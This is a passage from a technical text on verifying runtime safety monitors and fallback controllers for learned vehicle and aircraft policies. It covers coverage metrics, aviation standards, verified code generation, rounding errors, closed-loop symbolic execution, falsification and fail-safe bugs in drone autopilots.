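The second mutant would let the policy act about 4 m too close to the obstacle at 20 m/s. No test can kill the last mutant, because a command of exactly 2 produces an output of 2 either way. A solver can confirm this by proving that the two programs give the same output for every input.

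### Full coverage of a wrong rule

Now suppose the programmer makes the mistake from the previous section and uses the stopping condition, which ignores the sampling delay, as the threshold:

```c
double limit = 10.0 + speed*speed/10.0;
```

At 20 m/s this gives 50 m. The engineers write four tests at that speed:

| Gap (m) | Command (m/s²) | Expected output (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 49.99 | 1 | −5 |
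| 50 | −8 | −5 |
| 50 | 3 | 2 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 |

The tests cover every statement, branch and path, satisfy MC/DC, and check both sides of the threshold. All of them pass. But the third test expects the output that made the vehicle crash in the earlier example.

Coverage cannot reveal this fault because it measures only which code ran. It would still be 100% if the engineers deleted the last column of the table. Mutation testing does use the expected outputs, but it treats the existing program as correct. Expected outputs taken from the proved switching rule, which requires braking at 50 m, would expose the fault.

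### What aviation standards ask of the monitor

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. The American standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and it remains the current edition. EUROCAE's *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*, a 2026 training course from RTCA's European counterpart, teaches the equivalent European text. The coverage the standard requires depends on the worst effect a software failure could have:

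| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | MC/DC, branch and statement |
| B | hazardous | branch and statement |
| C | major | statement |
| D | minor | none |

Developers write the tests from the requirements and only then measure coverage. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be something nobody asked for. According to the standard's official commentary, which Cofer quotes, one purpose of the analysis is to help show the "absence of unintended functions". But if the requirement itself contains the 50 m threshold, the tests will confirm it.

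DO-333, a supplement from the same year, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Where proofs replace all the tests of some code, there are no test runs to measure, so developers must instead show that the analysis fully covers each requirement and that the set of requirements is complete. They must also look for unintended data flows and for code that serves no requirement. For the braking monitor, a complete set of requirements would specify an output for every input, including NaN. Developers must still run some tests on the actual processor.

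ASTM F3269, a standard on runtime assurance whose 2021 edition is still active, connects these rules to learned controllers. It requires the monitor, the switch, the fallback controller and the input manager, but not the learned policy, to reach the assurance level set by a safety assessment of the aircraft. If a monitor failure could be catastrophic, the monitor would normally need the evidence that DO-178C requires at level A.

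The standard also addresses the missing sampling delay by requiring designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery and deal with its effects. For the braking monitor, this includes the half second between checks.

"Coverage" has a different meaning in F3269. It refers to the operating conditions in which the protection works:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{RF}_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{M}_j}\Big).$$

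Here $D_{\text{RF}_i}$ is the set of conditions in which fallback controller $i$ is known to keep the system safe, and $D_{\text{M}_j}$ is the set in which monitor $j$ is known to detect trouble. The protection works only in conditions covered by at least one fallback controller and at least one monitor. Suppose the braking vehicle's range finder sees 100 m ahead and the engineers have established the vehicle's braking strength only on dry roads. Above about 26.6 m/s, the switching threshold exceeds 100 m, so an obstacle could already be too close when the range finder first detects it. The covered region is therefore dry roads at speeds up to 26.6 m/s, and ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system is used only there.

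### Why code coverage fails for a network

The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply inputs by weights, add the results and apply a fixed function to each sum, so almost every input runs the same code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are data, so the same test would still reach 100% coverage if someone replaced them all with random numbers. At the other extreme, if each of 300 neurons can be either on or off, path coverage could require tests for up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

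*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen level in at least one test. It depends on the network's weights, but it can still easily reach 100%. For example, a network might have two neurons, one active when the gap is above 30 m and the other when it is below 80 m. A single test at 50 m activates both, but it doesn't show how the network behaves at 20 m or 90 m.

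Experiments on larger networks also give little reason to rely on neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test images designed to increase neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured some of the networks' answers over others. Low neuron coverage may still show that the tests are too similar, but high coverage is poor evidence that a policy is safe.

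Mutation testing carries over better, although it too evaluates the tests and not the policy's safety. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) studied policies trained by reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error. They collected faults that developers had reported online, such as training for too few episodes or always starting from the same state. From these they derived 15 kinds of mutation and built eight into a tool. Training is random, so two policies from the same correct code can behave differently. One failed test is therefore not enough to kill a mutant, and the comparison has to be statistical. In four simulated environments, the tool could distinguish strong test generators from weak ones.

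### What regulators ask of the learned part

Regulators are shifting attention from the network's code to its data and operating conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate. According to *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026), EASA's guidance also requires them to verify that definition. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also expects the modelling data to cover the valid range of every input.

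For a small network, tests can cover that input range densely. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proposes this for systems with a few numerical inputs. A computer can test all billion combinations of three inputs with 1,000 values each, but it can't test every possible camera image.

Neither regulator had a general binding standard for machine learning in late 2026. EASA published proposed regulations in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to public comments. Meanwhile, EASA attaches special conditions to individual projects, based on guidance it published in 2024. That guidance focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and EASA initially excludes them from level A and B functions. A proposed new version, which EASA (2026) opened for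 comment until August, adds reinforcement learning.

The joint European and American standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, and a separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

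The FAA decides how to certify neural networks case by case. For example, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on an approach for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is a level D function, so DO-178C requires no structural coverage, which avoids the problem of measuring it.

A policy that steers an aircraft could need level A. Under ASTM's approach, the developer still has to persuade the regulator that the monitor and fallback controller contain every dangerous failure of the policy. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study, applies a different approach to a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. Its safety argument has to show that the specification captures what the system is supposed to do, that the system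 meets the specification, and that anything the system does beyond it is harmless. The third property serves the same purpose as structural coverage does for ordinary software. The study is not FAA policy, and developers would still have to find evidence for that property without relying on code coverage.

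## Checking that the deployed code matches the verified specification

A proof of a switching rule covers the rule's mathematical form, but a vehicle runs machine code. A programmer or code generator first translates the rule into source code, and a compiler then translates the source code into instructions for a particular processor. The drone's velocity clamp failed at the second translation, since it mishandled NaN only after compilation.

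Code generators can have bugs too. Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors (unrelated to the AI assistants of that name), includes a function that returns the sign of a number. The C code it generated for this function used to return 1 for zero instead of 0. Suppose a monitor is specified to brake whenever an obstacle is near and the sign of the closing speed is 1. The specification would let a vehicle parked near a wall drive away. The generated code would compute a sign of 1 for the parked vehicle and never release the brakes.

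### Proving the compiler or checking its output

A verified compiler comes with a proof that, for every program it accepts, the compiled code behaves as the source code specifies. CompCert is such a compiler for C. Vélus builds on it to compile Lustre, a language close to Copilot, to assembly code. One proof covers every later compilation, but *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) points out that such projects have tended to take several people several years.

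Proof-carrying code requires a proof for each compiled program rather than for the compiler. The compiler adds logical annotations to its output, and an independent tool uses them to prove the output correct. If the annotations state the right property, a compiler bug does no harm because faulty code fails the check.

Translation validation works with an unmodified compiler. After each compilation, a separate program tries to prove that the output matches the input. The proof covers only that compilation, which is enough for engineers who deploy a single monitor.

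Engineers can also check conformance at run time instead of examining the code. ModelPlex, for example, compares each command with what the proved model allows. This works even for a controller too complicated to analyse, but it checks only the steps the vehicle takes, so it detects a fault only when the fault occurs.

### How CopilotVerifier checks a monitor

Scott and colleagues had to assure an existing compiler on a limited budget, so they chose translation validation. They built their tool, CopilotVerifier, in just under a year.

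Their running example is a thermostat. It averages the last five readings from a temperature probe, then calls `heaton` if the average is below 18 °C or `heatoff` if it is above 21 °C. The surrounding software supplies these two functions, known as handlers. In a safety monitor, a handler would apply the brakes.

A Copilot specification describes endless streams of values, but the C program has a fixed amount of memory. It keeps the five latest temperatures in an array, where each new one overwrites the oldest, and a variable `idx` marks the oldest entry. All five entries start at 19.5. If the first reading is 38.2, the array holds 38.2 followed by four entries of 19.5, whereas the last five values of the stream are four 19.5s followed by 38.2. Reading the array from `idx` onwards gives the stream's order. The average is now 23.2 in both, so the heating goes off.

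CopilotVerifier proves that this correspondence always holds. If $s$ is the stream and $n$ the number of steps so far, then

$$s(n+i) = \text{array}\big[(\text{idx}+i) \bmod 5\big] \qquad \text{for } i = 0, \dots, 4.$$

The proof is a one-step induction, like the check on the braking monitor's stored output in the section on symbolic execution:

1. The verifier checks that the correspondence holds at the start. This takes five proof goals, one for each 19.5.
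2. It gives each of the five temperatures a symbol and assumes that the correspondence holds at some arbitrary moment.
3. It advances the specification by one step and executes one step of the C program symbolically.
4. It asks an SMT solver whether the two could now differ.

For the thermostat, the single step produces 44 goals. Ten compare temperatures in the stream with those in the array, and 30 check that the program never reads or writes outside the array. The last four concern the two handlers. The verifier replaces each with a stub that records its arguments and the path condition under which the program calls it. The solver then has to show that the program calls each handler exactly when the specification requires, and with the same argument as in the specification.

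The result holds for runs of any length. Such a step-by-step match between two systems is called a bisimulation. The generated code has no loops or recursion, so symbolic execution of a step always ends.

The team ran the tool on Copilot's own test examples and found the error in the sign function and several other bugs. Some generated programs accessed memory outside their arrays, and some were not valid C. Copilot's developers have fixed all of these bugs. They already used randomised testing, but Scott and colleagues think these tests would probably have missed some of the memory errors. An older check compiled each specification to C in two ways and compared the resulting programs, so it could not detect a mistake that both shared.

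A more realistic example is a monitor that decides whether a drone is "well clear" of another aircraft. It raises an alarm if the two are, or soon will be, too close both horizontally and vertically. All its inputs come from outside and it stores no history, so the only substantial goal left to prove is that the program raises the alarm exactly when the specification does. The formula is large, but the solver proves it in less than a second.

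CopilotVerifier has also checked monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The evidence for flying them consisted of CopilotVerifier's proof, along with randomised tests and memory measurements that examined whether the monitors could crash and how much time and memory they used.

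### What the proof leaves to trust

The well-clear goal is easy to prove because CopilotVerifier leaves floating-point operations uninterpreted by default, so the solver does not calculate anything. It treats multiplication, for instance, as an unknown function that always gives equal outputs for equal inputs. If the C program applies the same operations to the same values in the same order as the specification, the results must agree, whatever the operations do. Because division is also uninterpreted, the verifier doesn't check whether a floating-point divisor could be zero.

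The check can also reject correct code. If the specification divides the constants 150 and 255, the C compiler does the division in advance and stores 0.588. The solver treats division as an unknown function, so it cannot show that the function's value for 150 and 255 equals the stored number. An optional mode models standard floating-point arithmetic, but it stops if the specification uses a function such as sine.

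A proof's trusted computing base is everything that has to be correct for the proof to hold in practice. CopilotVerifier's includes Clang, which compiles the C program into the intermediate code that the verifier analyses. The verifier always runs Clang at its lowest optimisation level because higher levels rearrange memory, for example by replacing an array of length one with a single variable. If engineers build the deployed program with more optimisation or another compiler, they have to trust that its behaviour stays the same. The proof does not cover a fault like the one in the drone's clamp.

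The handlers are also part of the trusted base. The proof establishes that the monitor calls the braking function, but not that this function applies the brakes. It also assumes that no handler overwrites the monitor's memory.

Some specifications can be verified only if the user adds assumptions. Scott and colleagues give the example of an array of length two with an index that alternates between 1 and 0. The index is always valid, but the verifier starts each step with a symbol that could stand for any index, so it cannot rule out 7. The user has to declare that the index stays below 2. The verifier assumes this declaration is true, so a wrong one could hide a real fault.

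### Rust monitors with built-in annotations

*Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) takes an approach close to proof-carrying code for Lola, another stream language for monitors. The compiler translates Lola into Rust, a programming language with strict rules about which code may change which data, and writes annotations into the program. The verification toolkit Viper uses these annotations to prove that the monitor computes the right output, never makes a memory error and never gets stuck.

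In one example, the monitor raises an alarm when a drone's altitude is below 200 in three consecutive readings. The Lola specification refers to the whole history of the flight, but the monitor discards old readings. The compiler connects the two by adding a ghost memory that keeps every reading. The annotations specify that the few values in the real memory always equal the latest ones in the ghost memory. No data flows from the ghost memory back into the monitor, so engineers can delete the ghost memory after the proof without changing what the monitor does.

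Compilation took less than ten milliseconds, but the proofs took much longer. Over 20 runs, the median was 225 seconds for the altitude monitor and about 15 minutes for a network traffic monitor, whose slowest run took nearly 90 minutes. A third specification, for recognising the phases of a drone's flight, failed at first because a divisor that depended on the inputs could be zero. After the team rewrote it without division, four runs succeeded, two had not finished after three hours, and four crashed or reported that some assertions might not hold. The program was the same each time, so a failed run may result from the path the solver's search happened to take rather than from a fault in the program.

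The Lola compiler writes both the code and the annotations. If it mistranslated the specification in the same way in both, Viper would accept the result. CopilotVerifier is less exposed to this problem because a separate library interprets the specification. The Lola proofs also cover only the Rust source, so engineers still have to trust the Rust compiler.

### How rounding breaks a proved inequality

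Even a perfect translation of the source code leaves another gap, because the proof of the switching rule uses exact real numbers and processors round. Take the braking monitor at 16 m/s, on an imaginary processor that keeps only three significant digits. The exact threshold is

$$10.25 + 8 + 28.9 = 47.15 \text{ m}.$$

The processor rounds 10.25 to 10.2, because the usual rule rounds ties to the even digit, and computes 47.1. A vehicle 47.1 m from the obstacle therefore passes the check. If the policy accelerates as hard as it can until the next check and the monitor then brakes, the vehicle stops 9.95 m from the obstacle, 5 cm too close.

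A real processor's rounding error is far too small to matter on the road, but it leaves a gap in the proof. The induction requires the exact inequality at every step, so if the inequality fails by any amount, the next step no longer follows. CopilotVerifier shows that the code performs the same floating-point operations as the specification, but the specification also rounds, so the gap remains.

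One way to account for rounding error is to prove a slightly stricter property than necessary. If a computed value must not exceed 1 and the rounding error is at most 0.01, it is enough to prove that the exact value never exceeds 0.99. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (Khalife, Garoche and Farhood, 2025) does this for controllers with many variables, whose invariants are ellipsoids. It bounds the rounding error, shrinks the ellipsoid to match, and proves the stricter property over the real numbers with Frama-C, a verification tool for C.

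They also write the plant's equations next to the controller as ghost code, which exists only for the proof. In one example, the ghost code describes a hovercraft with four thrusters. The proof then covers the controller and the hovercraft together, without changing the controller code that will run. The method works for linear controllers and for some controllers whose coefficients vary with operating conditions, so it suits a fallback controller better than a neural network.

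### Checking the computed result separately

Rounding matters most for a filter that selects the permitted command nearest to the policy's. When such a filter intervenes, the command it selects normally lies on the boundary of the permitted set, because any larger change would be unnecessary. The safety margin in exact arithmetic is then zero, so rounding determines whether the computed command falls just inside or just outside the boundary.

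*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) separates finding a command from checking it. The filter handles a single safety condition of the form $a^\top u \ge b$, where $u$ lists the commands to the actuators, each of which has its own limits. It first computes a candidate $\hat u$ with ordinary arithmetic. It then recomputes $a^\top \hat u - b$ with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so the exact value must lie between them. The filter accepts the command if the lower bound is at least zero for both this value and the distance to every actuator limit.

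On the three-digit processor, interval arithmetic would put the braking threshold between 47.1 and 47.2 m. A vehicle 47.2 m away certainly passes the check, and one 47.0 m away certainly fails. At 47.1 m the check is inconclusive, so a conservative monitor would brake.

If the filter cannot verify its candidate command, it can check the command that makes $a^\top u$ as large as possible, with every actuator at its most helpful limit. If the upper bound for that command is below zero, the filter has proved that no command can meet the condition. Otherwise the case stays unresolved. An ordinary solver may fail without showing whether a safe command exists. In a benchmark with 1,920 solvable problems, one of MATLAB's standard methods failed on seven, all close to the limit of what the actuators could achieve.

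In the same benchmark, the margin for the new filter's commands should have been at least zero, but the worst was $-5.63 \times 10^{-12}$. Autenrieb and colleagues measured this with ordinary arithmetic and did not run the interval check in these experiments, so only its proof supports the check. The proof covers the numbers stored in the computer, but not sensor errors or what the vehicle does between samples.

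### VeriPhy's chain of proofs

VeriPhy combines several of these ideas and carries a proof from a hybrid program down to machine code. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, demonstrated it on a small robot that drives down a corridor. The robot may choose any speed up to $V$ if the distance to the next obstacle is at least $\varepsilon V$, where $\varepsilon$ is the longest time between checks. Otherwise it must stop. The chain has four links:

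1. An engineer proves in KeYmaera X that the model is safe.
2. ModelPlex derives one monitor for the controller and one for the plant, and combines them with the untrusted controller and the fallback in a program called the "sandbox". KeYmaera X proves that the sandbox is safe.
3. VeriPhy replaces the sandbox's real numbers with intervals. A proof in another theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, shows that this is sound.
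4. CakeML, a verified compiler, produces machine code for ARM or x64 processors.

The intervals fit the sandbox well. If rounding leaves a comparison undecided, the sandbox rejects the command and uses the fallback. The proof allows the fallback at any time, so an undecided comparison can reduce performance but not safety.

Using several theorem provers brings more software into the trusted base. Bohrer and colleagues include about 12,000 lines for the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, the prover behind CakeML. They also include a handwritten parser and some definitions that the team translated by hand from one prover to the other. The solvers for real arithmetic must be correct, and the untrusted controller must not be able to write to the sandbox's memory. However, a verified proof checker rechecks KeYmaera X's proofs, so a false safety proof would get through only if errors in the cores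 of KeYmaera X and Isabelle/HOL coincided.

### Checking conformance while the vehicle drives

VeriPhy's guarantee also depends on the plant monitor. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) applies VeriPhy to a vehicle that accelerates and steers along a series of waypoints. The safety proof required 279 manual interactions with KeYmaera X, and a second proof, that the vehicle can always still reach its next waypoint, required 589. Both proofs hold for any braking strength, time between checks and tolerance, so engineers can reuse them on other vehicles that fit the model.

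The team tested the monitor on a simulated car with a tolerance of 1 m. The car never violated the safety requirement, and the controllers' commands failed the check at most 4.7% of the time. The plant check, which tests whether the car's motion matches the plant model, failed far more often. For controllers that steer in proportion to the error, it failed between 4% and 14% of the time on two slower courses, and 66% of the time on a course with wide curves at almost 30 m/s. When the plant check fails, the sandbox brakes, but the proof no longer guarantees that braking is safe. For most of the fast course, the only evidence of safety is therefore that the car did not violate the requirement in simulation.

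*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) adapted the same model to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Autoware's path-following controller is conventional code, but it is too intricate to model exactly, so the model allows any steering and acceleration that satisfy certain constraints. For example, the car must have enough distance left to reach the right speed by the next waypoint. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that if a car meets the constraints, it stays within a corridor around its path and has the right speed whenever it arrives at the waypoint.

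A script then checked recordings of simulated drives against the constraints. Ishii ran 163 routes through the Shinjuku district of Tokyo on two simulators and divided the recordings into stretches, each ending at a target waypoint. With a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the car met all the constraints and reached the target in 83.9% of stretches on the simpler simulator and 77.3% on the more detailed one. With a position tolerance of 0.05 m, the figures fell to 63.9% and 43.7%. At every setting, all stretches that met the constraints reached their targets.

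That last result is experimental, because the proof shows only that some sequence of accelerations would bring the car to its target, not that Autoware produces one. Ishii also excluded stretches whose recordings did not cover the whole approach to the target, which may have removed some misses.

The controller's settings limited acceleration and braking to 1 m/s², but the recordings showed values of up to 2.5 m/s², a discrepancy that a proof based on the settings would not have revealed. Ishii set the model's limit at 1.5 m/s² to accommodate most of these outliers, and the script flagged the rest as violations. The script is fast enough to run during a drive, but Ishii has so far used it only on recordings, where it can report a violation but not prevent one.

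## Testing monitor, fallback and vehicle together

A monitor can match its specification exactly and still cause a crash, because the specification may be wrong about when the monitor must act or what the vehicle is doing at that moment. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines such hazards in a proposed flight test where a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. In the paper's method, a command can be unsafe because it comes in the wrong situation, never comes, comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time.

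The braking vehicle can fail if its brakes engage late. Suppose the monitor's processor is busy, so the brakes engage 0.3 s after the check that calls for them. A vehicle that passed the previous check 64.35 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s accelerates for 0.8 s instead of 0.5 s. It reaches 21.6 m/s and stops 1 m from the obstacle instead of 10 m.

Braking for too short a time can also be dangerous. Suppose the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, and the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 64 m from an obstacle. Continuous braking would stop it 14 m from the obstacle. The monitor checks again every half second, however, and when the vehicle has slowed to 6 m/s it is 18.5 m away, just beyond the 18.15 m threshold for that speed. The policy therefore regains control and accelerates. The monitor then brakes again, but the vehicle stops 9.1 m from the obstacle, inside the 10 m limit. A latched fallback,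 which keeps control until it meets a set condition such as a standstill, would have avoided this.

A manoeuvre can cause harm when used in the wrong situation. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes how, on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of one of the company's driverless cars. The driverless car braked hard but hit the pedestrian, then stopped. Its software had two main responses to a collision: stay still, or pull over out of traffic. It classified this collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian forward.

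Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles with the old software, so ordinary test driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. A simulated test that stops at first contact would also miss it, because the harmful command came after it.

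### Following the code and the plant together

Symbolic execution of a monitor on its own allows any sensor reading in any cycle, including impossible sequences such as a vehicle being 60 m from an obstacle and then 5 m from it half a second later. Closed-loop symbolic execution adds a model of the plant, so the commands in one cycle limit the readings in the next.

In 2012, Majumdar, Saha and colleagues, in *CLSE*, presented an engine that does this for controllers written in C. The engineer supplies the code, linear differential equations for the plant, the time between samples, a set of starting states and a time horizon. The engine first lists the controller's paths, with a path condition and a formula for the output of each. In every cycle it then does the following:

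1. It finds the paths that at least one of the current states can take.
2. It splits the set of states into one piece for each path.
3. It computes the commands that each path can produce from its piece.
4. It uses the plant's equations to compute where each piece can be at the next sample.

Suppose the braking vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and its gap is anywhere from 60 to 70 m. This range splits into two pieces at 64.35 m, because the monitor brakes below that gap. Half a second later, the braking piece has a speed of 17.5 m/s and a gap between 50.6 and 55.0 m. In the other piece, the policy may choose any acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s², so the speed is then between 17.5 and 21 m/s and the gap between 54.1 and 60.6 m. The next check splits both pieces again where necessary.

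The result covers every starting state in the set, up to the time horizon. It assumes the plant model is right and the controller's running time is negligible, so it would not reveal the late braking above.

The plant model can limit the number of path sequences. In one test program, which had about 50 lines and two paths, the number of sequences did not grow with the length of the simulation, because the plant soon settled into a state where the controller could take only one path. A car's speed controller was harder to analyse, with 24 paths and six on-off inputs that gave 64 configurations. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that path explosion remains a problem.

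They also used the engine to measure the effect of sensor errors. It follows the system once with perfect sensors and once with errors up to a given limit, which may send the controller down a different path. For the two-path controller, errors of up to 0.01 in each of the plant's two variables led to deviations of up to 0.134 and 0.151 after 75 cycles. The analysis covered starting values between −0.5 and 0.5 and took an hour and a half.

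### Simulating the plant and solving for the code

Many plants are nonlinear, and some are available only as simulators whose equations are hard to extract. *Symbolic-Numeric Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Software* (Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2016) combines symbolic execution of the controller with simulation of the plant. The tool, S3CAMX, needs the controller's C code and a function that computes the plant's next state from its current state, a command and a length of time. The engineer also specifies the starting states, the unsafe states, the sampling period and the time horizon.

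The tool groups plant states into cells by dropping digits. If it drops everything after the decimal point, gaps of 64.2 m and 64.9 m fall into the same cell. The tool picks random states from a cell, simulates each for one sampling period and records which cells they reach. An SMT solver then determines which controller paths are possible from those cells and finds example commands for each path. The search continues until a chain of cells leads from a starting state to an unsafe one or it reaches the time horizon.

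Such a chain is only a candidate failure, because one simulated step may end at a gap of 64.2 m and the next may start at 64.9 m, so no single drive contains both. The tool therefore keeps another digit, making the cells ten times narrower in each variable, and searches again. It repeats this until it finds a violation that an engineer can reproduce from a particular starting state.

An example is a thermostat that runs five times a second. To protect the heater from rapid switching, its code holds the previous command after more than two changes. If the room starts between 69.9 and 70 °F, close to the temperature at which the heater turns off, the protection makes the heater unresponsive for too long. In the model, a room with the heater off cools from 70 °F to

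$$20 + 50e^{-0.5} \approx 50\ ^\circ\text{F}$$

in one second, below the permitted minimum of 52. S3CAMX found this failure in about nine seconds. Random testing took 20 minutes for 100,000 runs, of which 45 failed.

A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, since the random samples can miss a narrow transition between cells. The tool also treated the controller's numbers as real numbers, because its solver did not support floating point at the time. It would therefore have missed the NaN fault in the original braking monitor.

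### Searching for the smallest margin

Falsification needs no access to the code. It runs the complete system in simulation and uses each result to choose the next test. Instead of recording only a pass or a failure, it computes a robustness value, which is positive if the system met its requirement and negative if it did not. For the braking vehicle, this could be the smallest margin during the run,

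$$\rho = \min_t\,\big(g(t) - D\big).$$

An optimiser then looks for the starting conditions with the lowest value. Suppose the brakes deliver 4 m/s² and the policy always commands full acceleration. A run that starts 76 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s passes with 0.25 m to spare. From 75 m the vehicle violates the limit by about 0.4 m, and from 70 m by 5.4 m. The optimiser would keep trying shorter distances and find that a vehicle starting at 65 m hits the obstacle.

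Zutshi and colleagues compared S3CAMX with S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool, and with S3CAM, their earlier tool, which simulates the controller as well as the plant. The table gives the average time in minutes to find a violation, over ten runs with a limit of one hour each.

| System | Violations in random runs | S-TaLiRo | S3CAM | S3CAMX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 6 in 100,000 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.59 |
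| Engine fuel control | 1 in 100 | 0.25 | 16.15 | 13.45 |
| Electric motor | 0 in 100,000 | not found | not found | 0.63 |
| Eight-input mode selector | 0 in 100,000 | not found | not found | 0.18 |

The mode selector is hard to falsify by simulation alone because it fails only when four inputs are above 90 and four are below 10, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random inputs satisfy this condition once in a hundred million tries, and the margin gives an optimiser little guidance until all eight are right. However, the condition is written in the code, so a solver can get it from the path condition. On the other two systems, simulation alone found a violation. For the pendulum, the solver only added time. For the fuel control, both of the team's own tools were slower than S-TaLiRo, which Zutshi and colleagues attribute to an inefficient connection to the engine simulation software. The figures for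 S3CAMX also exclude the one-off listing of the controller's paths, which took nearly four hours for the pendulum.

Falsification is particularly useful for systems with a neural network, because it can treat the network as a black box. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images and steers it along the centre line. They varied the starting position, weather and time of day in a flight simulator. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centre line within ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of over 4,000 randomly chosen runs, and left the runway in 9.1%.

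The margins helped the team find the causes. A plot of the margins against distance along the runway showed a sharp drop near an intersection, where another runway hid the markings. When the team plotted them against time of day, they fluctuated on clear afternoons, as the aircraft's shadow moved across the image. To check that the shadow was responsible, the team turned off shadows in the simulator, and the fluctuations disappeared.

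They also replaced the network's position estimates with the true ones and reran the failed runs. All of them succeeded, so the steering code was not at fault. Engineers could test a monitored vehicle the same way, for example by giving the monitor perfect readings to see whether a crash came from the sensors or the fallback.

After retraining on more varied images, the best version of TaxiNet met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still failed at the intersection. TaxiNet had no safety monitor in these tests.

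### Fail-safes that cause crashes

The best evidence on faulty override logic comes from ArduPilot and PX4, the open-source drone autopilots. Both are conventional software, but their fail-safes resemble monitors for learned policies. The fail-safes track the drone's state and, when something goes wrong, switch to a simpler flight mode, such as landing or returning to the launch point.

In *Avis*, Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) first reviewed 394 bug reports for the two autopilots and kept the 215 that were clear and relevant. Mishandled sensor failures made up 20% of those bugs but 40% of the ones that caused crashes. Testing for mishandled failures is difficult because a drone that reads seven sensors a thousand times a second has over 100,000 combinations of failed sensors and failure times in every second of flight.

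The team's tool, Avis, runs the autopilot's code with a simulated drone and makes sensors fail. It relies on the observation that a failure has similar effects throughout one flight mode but often different effects in another. Avis therefore flies the mission once without faults to record when the mode changes, then tries combinations of failed sensors at each change. If the drone survives, Avis adds more failures at later mode changes. It tests other moments only after that. It also treats backup sensors of the same type as interchangeable, which cuts the number of checks for three compasses from 21 to 5.

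After every simulated millisecond, Avis checks whether the drone has crashed and whether it is still making progress. For the second check, it compares the drone's position, acceleration and mode with those in fault-free flights at the same moment. It reports a problem if the drone differs more from every fault-free flight than any two of those flights differ from each other. Fail-safe modes are exempt from this comparison but have their own rules. For example, a drone returning to its launch point must get closer to it.

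Avis found ten previously unknown bugs, six in ArduPilot and four in PX4, and the developers had confirmed two of them by publication. In the paper's list, five of the bugs led to crashes, three to drones flying away and two to failed take-offs, though the paper's text gives a lower number of ArduPilot crashes.

In one of the ArduPilot bugs, the fail-safe caused the crash. The drone was less than 2 m above the ground, at the end of a landing, when its motion sensors failed. The fail-safe abandoned the landing and started to fly the drone home by GPS. This would have been reasonable at normal altitudes, but GPS measures height too imprecisely for a manoeuvre so close to the ground. If the autopilot had ignored the failure and finished landing, the drone would have been safe. The landing took less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight, and Taylor and colleagues calculate that random testing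 would need nearly ten hours for a 98% chance of finding the bug, whereas Avis found it in one hour.

In another case, the compass failed between two waypoints, and ArduPilot kept using old readings as the drone turned. It lost track of the drone's heading and activated its landing fail-safe. Near the end of the descent, ArduPilot reset its estimate of the drone's state, and the drone crashed.

Each method in the comparison had two hours per mission:

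| Method | Unsafe conditions found | Known bugs found, out of 5 put back into the code |
|---|---|---|
| Avis | 165 | 5 |
| Bayesian fault injection with Avis's search order | 70 | 2 |
| Bayesian fault injection | 2 | 0 |
| Random | 5 | 0 |

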